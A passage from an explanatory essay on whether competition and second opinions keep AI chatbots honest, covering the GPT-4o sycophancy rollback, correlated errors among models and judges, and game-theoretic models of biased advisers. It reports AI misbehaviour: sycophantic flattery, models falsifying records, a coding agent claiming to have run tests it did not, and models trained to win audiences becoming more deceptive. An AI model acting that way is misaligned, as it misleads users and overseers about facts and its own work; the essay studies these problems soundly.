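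OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on April 28. By the next day, free users had it back and paying users were due to follow, according to a post by chief executive Sam Altman included in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Three days is too short for canceled monthly subscriptions to have reduced revenue much, so complaints are a more likely cause of the rollback than customers leaving. OpenAI may still have acted partly because it feared people would leave. Hirschman argued that complaints carry more weight when customers can go elsewhere.

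OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Some of the model's flattery therefore came from voice too, in the sense that users' reactions had shaped the update. People can approve of individual flattering answers and still object once they see how the model behaves overall. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and collect feedback from more users, but more feedback will help only if it captures those later objections.

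Unlike most honesty failures, this one began suddenly and affected a single product, and users could compare the new version with the one they remembered from the week before. People using a model that has always flattered them a little have no such comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024, which suggests that public complaint removed an extreme version of the problem but did little to change the ordinary level.

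### Evidence from telephones and airlines

Researchers have tested Hirschman's ideas in industries with better data. In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo studied complaints about local telephone service in the United States. They argue that competition could in theory either increase or reduce complaints, but they found considerable support for Hirschman's conjecture that customers complain less and switch more as an industry becomes more competitive.

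Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, studied tweets to major US airlines. People tweeted at an airline more when its punctuality got worse, especially in markets where it operated a large share of the flights. Airlines were also more likely to reply to customers in those markets. Passengers there have fewer alternatives, so they have more reason to complain, and the airline has more to gain from keeping them.

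If AI follows the same pattern, growing competition will lead to more switching and fewer complaints. This helps if the rivals differ in honesty, because people can move to the more honest ones. But it makes things worse if the rivals share a failure, because users who might have pressed one company to fix its model will instead move between models with the same fault. Hirschman also worried that the customers who care most about quality leave first, and they are often those who would have complained most effectively.

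The GPT-4o case fits the airline results, since ChatGPT still dominated the market in early 2025. But it is only one case, and the suddenness of the change may explain the outcry just as well. The airline and telephone studies also deal with faults that customers notice, such as a late flight or a dead line. Neither shows how people respond to faults they can't see, which may include a chatbot's dishonesty.

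### Whether audits would help

An independent audit could reveal dishonesty by testing models on questions whose answers the auditor knows. The results could alert users who hadn't noticed that a model was misleading them, and could help those who want to switch choose another provider.

The second benefit alone can be large. In the earlier example, users who left a dishonest provider were as likely to choose the other dishonest one as the honest one. If an audit led all of them to choose the honest provider, that provider's monthly gain would rise from 4.5 users to 10.5, even if users noticed no more falsehoods than before. Each dishonest provider would lose 5.25 users a month instead of 2.25, which would give its managers a stronger reason to investigate.

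If all three providers misled 20 percent of their users, an audit could not help anyone find a more honest one. But customers, journalists and regulators could cite the 20 percent figure to press the providers to fix a problem that a company looking only at its own customer numbers would not see.

It's uncertain whether users would act on audit results. The surge in switching when new models come out suggests that people respond to news about quality. But Awan and colleagues found that ChatGPT users rated its interface highest among their reasons for choosing it, while DeepSeek users rated recommendations from other people highest. In a YouGov survey of US users described in EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*, people considered ChatGPT and Gemini the most accurate platforms. They are also the two most widely used, so people may be judging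 accuracy by familiarity rather than evidence. Researchers could test whether audit results affect switching by showing honesty ratings to a random half of a group of subscribers and comparing how many in each half switched over the following months.

Audits also have to keep up with new models. In Lynch and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash often falsified records and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did, so a rating of the older model would have misled people about the newer one. Results also varied widely between tasks, and a single overall score would hide those differences. Employers and software companies are better able than individuals to interpret detailed results, and their choice of model affects many people who can't choose for themselves.

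The most useful audits would publish each model's result on each question, so that customers could see which failures they would avoid by switching. In the programming test, a CodeLlama user could see that MiniMax-M3 avoids most of CodeLlama's failures but still accepts half of the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. Checking every package name against the official list before installing a package would protect the user from these errors better than switching providers again.

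## Asking a second model

Asking a second model is easier than switching providers. A user who doubts an answer can paste the question into a rival's chatbot and get a second opinion within seconds. The value of that opinion depends on how likely the second chatbot is to give the same answer when that answer is false.

### How much a second answer adds

Suppose a claim is 50 percent likely to be true, and a model affirms 90 percent of true claims like it and 20 percent of false ones. If the model affirms this claim, the chance that it is true rises to

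(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82 percent.

Now a second model with the same rates also affirms the claim. If the two models' answers are independent, both affirm 81 percent of true claims (0.9 × 0.9) and 4 percent of false ones (0.2 × 0.2), so the chance that the claim is true rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.04), or 95 percent.

Correlated answers add less. A common measure of correlation between yes-or-no answers, written φ, is 0 when two models answer independently and 1 when they always answer alike. If each model affirms a certain kind of claim with probability p, both affirm it with probability

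p² + φp(1 − p).

If the two models' answers have a correlation (φ) of 0.6 among true claims and among false ones, both models affirm 86.4 percent of true claims and 13.6 percent of false ones. The second model's agreement then raises the probability that a claim is true from 82 to 86 percent. If the answers were independent within each group, agreement would raise it to 95 percent, even though the second model would be no more accurate.

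Disagreement, unlike agreement, remains equally strong evidence when the models' errors are correlated. If the second model denies what the first affirmed, the chance that the claim is true falls to 36 percent, whether φ is 0 or 0.6, because correlation makes disagreement rarer in the same proportion for true and false claims. But fewer falsehoods then lead to a disagreement. When one model has affirmed a falsehood, an independent second model contradicts it 80 percent of the time, while the correlated one does so 32 percent of the time.

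Sycophancy can make agreement nearly uninformative even when models' errors are uncorrelated. Suppose the wording of a question reveals what the user hopes to hear, so each model affirms 90 percent of true claims and 80 percent of false ones. One affirmation raises the chance that a claim is true from 50 to 53 percent, and two independent ones raise it to 56. A second opinion is more useful if the user leaves their own view out of the question. All these figures are for accidental false answers, and an adviser with a motive to mislead needs a different analysis.

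### Counting votes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how combining more than two opinions can improve accuracy. His jury theorem assumes that voters answer a yes-or-no question independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Increasing the (odd) number of voters then makes the majority more likely to be right, and with enough voters it is almost certain to be. If each voter is right 68 percent of the time, the majority is right 76 percent of the time with three voters and 87 percent with nine.

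If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected 25 answers from each of five open models to every question in four sets of yes-or-no questions. No way of combining the 125 answers was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was only 5.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The low accuracy is partly explained by how the exam was made, since its makers rejected questions that leading models could answer. But users face the same problem with any falsehood that most models have learned, and asking more models will only make it look more certain.

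Models also agree for reasons other than shared knowledge. In the same work, the researchers showed models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, though there was no right answer. Some pairs of models still matched well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score discounts agreement that comes from two models favoring the same letter.

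A formula from survey statistics converts correlation into an effective number of votes, which is how many independent opinions a panel is worth. If k voters' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average error is

(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average error of n independent voters has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

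Two models with a correlation of 0.6 count as 1.25 independent votes. As the number of models k grows, the effective number of votes n approaches 1/φ, where φ is the correlation, so even a thousand models with a correlation of 0.6 count as fewer than 1.7 votes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related result for voting, that when every pair of models is equally correlated, the error rate need not fall to zero as more models are added.

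The formula uses only the average correlation between pairs, and panels with the same average can perform very differently. Suppose models A, B and C each fail on two of four questions. In the first test, each model fails alone on one question and all three fail on the fourth. In the second, A and B fail on one question, A and C on another, B and C on a third, and nobody fails on the fourth. Every pair has a correlation of zero in both tests, so the formula gives three votes each time. But the majority is right on three questions in the first test and only one in the second.

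*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 330 open-ended math problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, compared with the 2.3 percent predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have helped with those 17, because every answer was wrong.

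### Nine models worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as the right answer. On average, the models mislabeled 32 percent of the pairs, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the formula, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

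The majority was right on 72.0 percent of pairs, and the best single model on 71.8 percent. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the majority by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. But a user can't just pick the best model, because they would need the right answers to identify it.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, well above the 68 percent accuracy of an average model. But if the models had been independent, unanimous answers would have been wrong about one time in 5,000 instead of one time in eleven.

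To allow for differences in difficulty, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the hundred people had disagreed about them. Kohli then simulated each model's answers independently, using its actual error rate in each group. The simulated majority was right 94 percent of the time, 22 points more than the real one. Differences in difficulty explained only 7 percent of that gap, or 13.5 percent when Kohli used ten groups instead of three.

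Kohli's control uses a measure of difficulty that comes from people, so it can't misclassify a blind spot shared by the models as a hard question. Jo and colleagues showed that this error can occur when a method estimates difficulty from the models' own failures.

However, the control may miss items that people find easy and language models find hard. Suppose each of the nine models errs on 77 percent of the hardest 30 percent of items and on 13 percent of the rest, and that their errors are otherwise independent. Their errors would then have an average correlation of about 0.39, as Kohli found. If human disagreement doesn't pick out those hard items, the control will remove almost none of the correlation, even though item difficulty causes all of it.

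The labels are another weakness. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, and 36 of these were among the third of items that people disagreed about most. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the people chose the "right" label. In those cases the models may have shared a reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence.

Two other results suggest that ambiguity isn't the main cause. On the 179 items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. The models' shared errors also lean toward seeing contradictions. On about half of the 51 items, the models typically saw a contradiction where most people did not, although people labeled only 16.5 percent of all items as contradictions. That looks like a shared habit rather than general difficulty. Kohli's control therefore shows that disagreement among people explains little of the correlation, but not how much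 would remain after allowing for what language models find difficult.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering slightly raised their average correlation, to 0.46, and slightly lowered the majority's accuracy, to 69 percent. Choosing models from different companies helped little, as one would expect from Kim and colleagues' leaderboard results. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

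### When one model marks another's work

A user can ask a second model to check the first model's answer rather than answer the same question itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether models grade each other fairly.

They began with a measure of similarity called CAPA, a form of error consistency that treats different wrong answers as disagreement. For each question, it takes the probability that two models would choose the same option, given the probabilities that each assigns to every option. Let c be the average of this over all questions. For questions with K options, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two models assign to the right one. Independent models would match at a rate of

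e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(K − 1),

and CAPA is (c − e)/(1 − e). Suppose two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right, and both are wrong on 12 percent. Their error consistency is 0.5 whatever wrong answers they give. If each is certain of its answers, their CAPA is 0.54 when those wrong answers are always the same and 0.19 when they never are.

Nine models then marked the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more like itself. More accurate models deserve higher scores and may also resemble a capable judge, so Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. The relationship remained for every judge, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 percent of the time, although the small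 Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 41 percent to the Llama model's 51.

A judge model that treats a falsehood as true will mark it correct in any answer, so models that make similar errors benefit most, even without favoritism. The danger to the user is the same either way, because the judge is most likely to approve the mistakes it would have made itself.

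Goel and colleagues also divided 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers only observed the trend, and to show that similarity causes the bias in marking, they would have to make a model less similar to others without making it worse, which they call an open problem.

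A different kind of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with products called decision models on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by one decision model, Jev. Some of these shared errors may reflect unclear instructions, because the human grades may have followed conventions that neither kind of judge was told about.

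### Forecasts that miss together

Asking several models is tempting in forecasting, since nobody can look up the answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between the three models' errors was 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models act as a single oracle with some noise.

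The figure sounds much worse than it is, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Imagine two forecasters who ignore the questions and pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1. If half the outcomes are yes, the variance of the outcomes is 1/4 and the variance of each set of forecasts is 1/12. The correlation between the two forecasters' errors is then

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

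Two people guessing blindly would therefore score almost as high as the three models. Spiro compares 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but takes the human figures from earlier work instead of calculating them for the same questions.

The direction of the models' errors is better evidence that they share a fault. All three overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would keep most of that bias, and a user who saw three similar numbers would have no sign of it.

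### Programs written separately

The idea that independent authors make independent mistakes was popular in software engineering long before language models. Engineers proposed having several teams write the same program, running all the versions, and accepting the majority's output. Airbus used two programs to control the wing flaps of its A310.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of these, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent.

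The researchers did not think the specification was to blame. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, and forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Students at different universities also made some of the same mistakes. People with no shared training data or developer can still make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem mislead almost everyone in the same way.

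By the published counts, comparing the programs' answers in this experiment would still have caught nearly all the failures. At least one of the 27 programs failed on about 16,500 of the million tests, and on 92 percent of those only one did. Tests on which two or more programs failed were ten times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, but no more than eight programs failed on any one test, so a vote of all 27 would have been right every time. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it fails.

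In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using three programming languages and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Forty-eight of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

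The researchers then simulated a vote among every possible group of three programs. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times. About two thirds of the groups never failed. Voting removed two thirds of the failures, a large gain for little effort. But if the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure per million tests, given the programs' individual failure rates.

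### What disagreement still catches

In Kohli's study, the majority was wrong on 37 percent of the items where at least one of the nine models disagreed, compared with 9 percent where none did. At least one model disagreed with about 250 of the majority's 280 wrong answers, but also with about 430 of its right answers. A user who investigated every disagreement would have had to check two thirds of all the answers.

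Disagreement between models can reveal errors that other checks have missed. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a migration project in which a faulty translation passed as correct. The researchers noticed the error only because they tried a second model to save money and got a different result. They recommend treating disagreement as a reason to investigate rather than proof of an error, since both models may be right when a task has several good answers.

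A second model can also catch mistakes that the first makes confidently. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) had one small open model answer questions and measured how much probability another model gave to the words in each answer. On multiple-choice questions, the second model gave a wrong answer lower probability than a right one in 73 percent of comparisons. The answering model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer in only 59 percent, not much better than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The second model did not have to be much more capable than the one it checked.

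Chatbot users can't normally see these probabilities. Measures that compare the second model's own answer with the first model's can detect errors even better, though they take more computing. Asking the second model whether the first answer is correct worked much less well on the math problems where Gorbett and Jana tried it, so a user is better off putting the original question to the second model in a fresh conversation, without showing it the first answer.

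Comparing models works best for catching fabrications specific to one model. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of Rust code, rival models shared only a minority of the nonexistent names they produced. Three chatbots gave three different guesses at what "PGGB" stood for. An invented name, date or quotation can take so many forms that two models rarely produce the same one unless they learned it from the same source.

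Asking a second model also works where models respond differently to temptation, as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did when users asked for impossible software without applying pressure. Concealment is harder to catch by comparing models' answers. If a coding agent says it ran the tests when it didn't, another company's chatbot can't tell unless the user gives it the agent's log.

When two models disagree, the user usually needs evidence from another source to know which to believe. In one of Chen's experiments, the best of 15 models answered 92 percent of questions correctly, and at least one of the 15 was right on 97 percent. Choosing perfectly among them could have raised accuracy by more than four percentage points. Chen asked GPT-5-mini to pick the best model for each question from descriptions of the models' strengths, and it picked the same one every time. Three other automatic methods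 also captured little or none of the gain.

### Finding a more independent check

The best check on a model is one whose errors are independent of the model's. Cohen and colleagues proved that developers can't always get this independence by training more models on the same data. If a rare kind of case is missing from the data, the models may all fail on it because they learned nothing that distinguishes it from other cases. Retraining them with different random settings doesn't help. In their example, reducing the chance of such a joint failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 takes about twice as much data. A user can often get independent information more easily from a source other than a model.

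**Registries.** An official registry shows whether something exists. Zheng and colleagues used one to identify the wrong names in AI-written Rust code. Suppose a registry confirms 99 percent of real names and 1 percent of false ones, and its mistakes are independent of the model's. In the example at the start of this section, its confirmation would raise the chance that the claim is true from 82 to 99.8 percent, compared with 95 percent for confirmation by a second independent model. But a registered package may still be unsafe, because an attacker may have claimed a name that chatbots invented.

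Primary sources are a stronger check than a web search. In *Noland v. Land*, opening the cited decisions and searching for the quoted words would have exposed the invented quotations. For the photograph of Mariam Dawwas, the primary source was AFP, whose photographer took it. In a web search, ten pages that copied one planted story amount to a single source, and two chatbots with live search may both find one of those pages.

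**Executable checks.** Running a program or verifying a proof tests the result directly, without relying on a model's judgment. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that extra answers help in math and programming because a checker can discard the wrong ones. But if every model gives the same wrong answer, there is no right answer for the checker to select. Tests also miss errors. All 27 of Knight and Leveson's programs passed 200 tests, and 21 of them then failed at least once in the next million, although even the worst failed less than 1 percent of the time. Tests that someone else wrote are safer than tests from the model that wrote the code, because that model's tests may repeat the misunderstanding in its code.

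Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same three sets of questions, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate assumes people are interchangeable and takes their labels from the same pool used to define the right answers, so it is probably too high. Spiro found that the Metaculus community's forecasts were much more accurate than the models', with an average squared gap between forecast and outcome of 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. Some of that advantage may come from the forecasters' ability to follow the news, since the models saw only a question and its background.

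Human experts can share mistakes with each other, as the two dermatologists in Toups and colleagues' data did, and an expert who asks a chatbot first is no longer an independent check on it. Spiro looked for signs of chatbot influence in forecasts on 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. The community's forecasts moved toward the models' views, but no more than one would expect from people learning what was happening. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence.

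When only another model is available, measured correlations are a better guide to choosing it than company names. In Kohli's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 0.16 with Meta's Llama 4 Scout. By the formula, Gemini and Claude together were worth 1.25 votes, while Gemini and Llama were worth 1.72. Llama's error rate was within two percentage points of Claude's, so a Gemini user would have gotten a much more independent opinion and given up little accuracy by choosing Llama over Claude. Chen found that a varied panel with low correlations outperformed repeated answers from one model of similar quality.

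These correlations come from particular tasks and from models that companies have since replaced, so users can't assume the same pairs are still a good choice. Audits that published each model's result on each question would also provide current correlations. Even if the average correlation among Kohli's nine models fell by half, they would be worth only about 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. For a claim that a registry, document or test can settle, checking it that way is likely to be more reliable than asking all nine models.

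## When competition between biased advisers brings out the truth

An adviser with a stake in the user's decision may give a false answer on purpose, and may adjust it to what a rival is likely to say. A developer can do the same when it decides how its model will answer. Whether it helps the user to consult a second adviser depends mostly on whether both advisers gain from the same falsehoods.

### Two advisers who know the truth

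*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) analyzes a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Both experts know the right decision exactly, but each wants one that is somewhat higher or lower.

Suppose a homeowner needs between 0 and 100 rolls of insulation, with every amount equally likely, and the loss from a mistake grows with the square of its size. A seller knows the right amount but would like to sell 2.5 rolls more. If the homeowner believed exact numbers, the seller would inflate them, so the seller can credibly convey at most which of four ranges contains the right amount: 0–10, 10–30, 30–60 or 60–100. The homeowner then buys the middle amount of that range: 5, 20, 45 or 80. If the right amount is exactly 60, the seller would like to sell 62.5, which is equally far from 45 and 80. The seller prefers to sell 45 if the right amount is just below 60 and 80 if it is just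 above, so the seller gains nothing by naming the wrong range.

Now the homeowner also asks a second seller, who wants to sell about 11 rolls more than necessary. This seller has no reason to object when the first one exaggerates slightly. If the homeowner uses both answers, the homeowner can learn at most whether the right amount is roughly 0–1, 1–13, 13–34 or 34–100. The last range is so wide that the homeowner would do better to ignore the second seller. Krishna and Morgan proved that adding an adviser who is biased in the same direction, and at least as strongly, never helps.

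Suppose the homeowner instead asks a builder, who will install the insulation for a fixed fee and would therefore like to install less. The builder answers first, and the homeowner buys that many rolls unless the seller names a number at least 5 higher, in which case the homeowner buys the seller's number. Say the right amount is 40 rolls and the seller would like to sell 42.5. If the builder says 40, the seller can get only 45 or more by objecting, which is no closer to 42.5, so the seller agrees. If the builder says 38, the seller objects and says 43, which is worse for the builder than 40. The builder therefore tells the truth, however few rolls he would like to install. The method fails only above 95 rolls, where the seller has no believable higher number to name.

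The table compares typical errors (the square root of the average squared error). The two sellers' biases come from Krishna and Morgan's own example, rescaled to rolls:

| Whom the homeowner uses | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 29 rolls |
| Seller who wants 2.5 more | 9 rolls |
| Seller who wants 11 more | 18 rolls |
| Both sellers | 16 rolls |
| Builder who wants fewer, then seller who wants 2.5 more | 0.3 rolls |

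Opposed advisers don't always help. If the seller wants at least 50 rolls too many and the builder at least 50 too few, together they reveal nothing. If only one of them is that extreme, the more moderate one has to speak second. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that letting opposed advisers rebut each other can get them to reveal the whole truth.

The theory assumes that both advisers know the right answer, that everyone knows both biases, and that each adviser speaks once, with the second hearing the first. It also compares the most informative outcomes possible, although there is always an outcome in which everyone ignores the advice. Few of these conditions hold for chatbot users, who rarely know how a model is biased and usually ask each model separately. If neither seller knew about the other, combining their answers would reduce the error only from 9.1 rolls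 to 9.0. Real models also contain different information, so comparing two with the same bias can still correct honest mistakes.

### Mixing the goals of rival models

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, extended this kind of analysis to any number of AI models and to whole conversations. Let u(a, y) be how good action a is for the user when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be how good it is for developer i. Their condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

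|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every set of facts. If ε is small, some weighted mix of the developers' goals closely matches the user's goal, even if no single developer's does. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

In the main example, a doctor consults models that drug companies make or sponsor. Each company wants patients to get good treatment but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose drug A is worth 0.5 to a patient and drug B 0.6, and each company gains an extra 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its drug. Company A then values the two drugs at 0.7 and 0.6, so it prefers the worse one. Company B values them at 0.5 and 0.8. The two biases cancel in an equal mix, which gives 0.6 and 0.7, each 0.1 above the drug's value to the patient. Setting c to −0.1 removes this difference, so ε is zero.

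Collina and colleagues proved three main results about equilibria, meaning situations in which no developer could gain by changing its model alone.

In the first, the user consults every model. If a single honest model could lead the user to the best action, the user does almost as well in any equilibrium, losing at most 2ε. To see why, let H be the average outcome if one developer switched to complete honesty, and E the equilibrium outcome. No developer gains by switching, so Uᵢ(H) ≤ Uᵢ(E) for each of them. Taking the weighted average gives

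u(H) − c − ε ≤ Σ wᵢUᵢ(H) ≤ Σ wᵢUᵢ(E) ≤ u(E) − c + ε,

and therefore u(E) ≥ u(H) − 2ε. If the equilibrium were much worse for the user than honesty, it would also be worse for at least one developer, which would then switch to honesty.

The second result allows for a user who sometimes picks a worse option. An honest model then only has to convey roughly how good each option is, but the guarantee is weaker and needs further assumptions about the information available to the user and the models.

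In the third, the user tests all the models and then relies on the best one, as someone choosing a provider might. The loss is again at most 2ε, now measured against what a perfectly aligned model could achieve, even if that is far from ideal.

Advisers with opposed goals can fail to bring out the truth if they ignore each other. In another of their examples, two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the goals of a prosecutor and a defense attorney add up exactly to the judge's. If each lawyer plans as if the judge will hear nobody else, the prosecutor calls everyone guilty, and the defense attorney calls all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones innocent. The judge then reaches the right verdict two times in three, which is no better than convicting everyone without listening. The first result guarantees that the judge would always reach the right verdict if the two lawyers took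 each other into account.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of imperfect models can match a user's goal. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios, treated its ratings as the user's goal, and reworded its instructions 100 times to imitate 100 imperfect models. The best weighted mix had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single version. When the goal was people's average ratings of films, the reduction was 71 to 75 percent. A plain average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single version. A mix of nine language models' opinions also matched survey respondents' answers better than any one model's did.

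The moral test could not have revealed a shared bias, because GPT-4.1-mini supplied both the goal and the imperfect copies. The film test is more convincing because people supplied the goal, but its 100 "models" were rewordings of one set of instructions rather than products of rival companies.

The researchers also simulated markets with up to six developers, using made-up goals and film ratings. The user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and in most cases going from one developer to two brought a large gain.

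A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers users who want different things. It finds that competition can protect every user if developers tailor their models to each user. If everyone gets the same model, the same condition allows equilibria in which users learn almost nothing. A developer may withhold information that would help everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it.

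### A bias that every developer shares

The drug example works because the doctor has to choose one of the drugs. Suppose the patient would be best off with no drug, which is worth 0.65 to the patient and to both companies. An equal mix of the companies' goals gives drug A 0.6, drug B 0.7 and no drug 0.65, so drug B ranks first. No other weights rank "no drug" above both drugs either, because both companies gain when the doctor prescribes something, even though they disagree about which drug it should be.

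More generally, suppose each developer's goal is

Uᵢ = u + g + sᵢ,

where g is a gain that all developers share and sᵢ is a gain specific to developer i. Any weighted mix is then

Σ wᵢUᵢ = u + g + Σ wᵢsᵢ.

The specific gains can cancel, but g remains because the weights add up to 1. The constant c can remove g only if g is the same for every action, in which case it wouldn't bias the advice.

Time spent with a chatbot could be such a gain. Suppose a lonely user is deciding whether to keep chatting, which is worth 0.5 to them, or call a friend, which is worth 0.6. Every developer gains an extra 0.2 if the user keeps chatting, so all developers, and every mix of their goals, value chatting at 0.7 and calling at 0.6. The smallest possible ε is then 0.1, and the theory allows the user to lose up to 0.2. Since the two options differ by only 0.1, the guarantee doesn't rule out the worse one. Adding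 more developers with the same interest would not improve the guarantee.

This version leaves out one reason for honesty, which is that companies want customers. Collina and colleagues assume that developers care about what the user does, not whose model the user chooses. Suppose three developers have 100 users each and earn $10 a month from each user by encouraging long conversations, or $8 by giving honest advice. A developer that switches to honesty earns less unless it attracts at least 25 new users. Honest advice may well attract people if they can recognize it. If they can't, all three developers can stay biased without losing customers overall, as in Hirschman's case where competition hides a decline shared by all the firms.

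### Whether training errors scatter around the right target

Developers may also try to serve users and simply miss. Collina and colleagues show that this could be enough for the condition to hold if each model's goal is an independent random draw whose average is exactly the user's goal. With |A| possible actions and |Y| possible sets of facts, a plain average of k models' goals comes within ε of the user's everywhere, except with probability δ, if

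k > (ln(2|A||Y|) − ln δ) / (2ε²).

With two actions, two sets of facts, an ε of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula requires 254 models. This estimate is conservative, so fewer would often be enough, but only a handful of companies build leading models.

A more serious problem is that the models' values may not center on the user's goal. Suppose models overvalue agreeing with the user by 0.1 on average, and each model's value also varies randomly by about 0.2. Averaging 100 independent models reduces the random variation to about 0.02 but doesn't reduce the average bias of 0.1.

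The evidence suggests that sycophancy biases models in the same direction, since every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned toward the user's side. It is also doubtful that models are independent of one another, because Kohli found that their errors were correlated. However, those were errors in judging sentences, and models' goals could vary more.

### Training models to win customers

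Competition can push models toward the same bias if they all learn to please the same audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such training affects honesty. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. They had instructed the models to be truthful.

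The paper's summary reports that a 6.3 percent gain in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent gain in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The sales and election pairs combine figures from different training runs. The table below matches each gain with deception in the same run, using the method that also taught models to predict the audience's reasons:

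| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six rows, but most of the increases were small. In sales, they amounted to three or four extra deceptive pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. Deception clearly increased in Qwen's social media posts, while Llama's became more accurate. Training for popularity can therefore increase deception, but doesn't do so reliably.

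The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales claims still rose by 18 percent on average, but election disinformation did not change.

Real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that the false claims persuaded people. El and Zou point out that real customers can use outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, and suggest repeating the training with human feedback.

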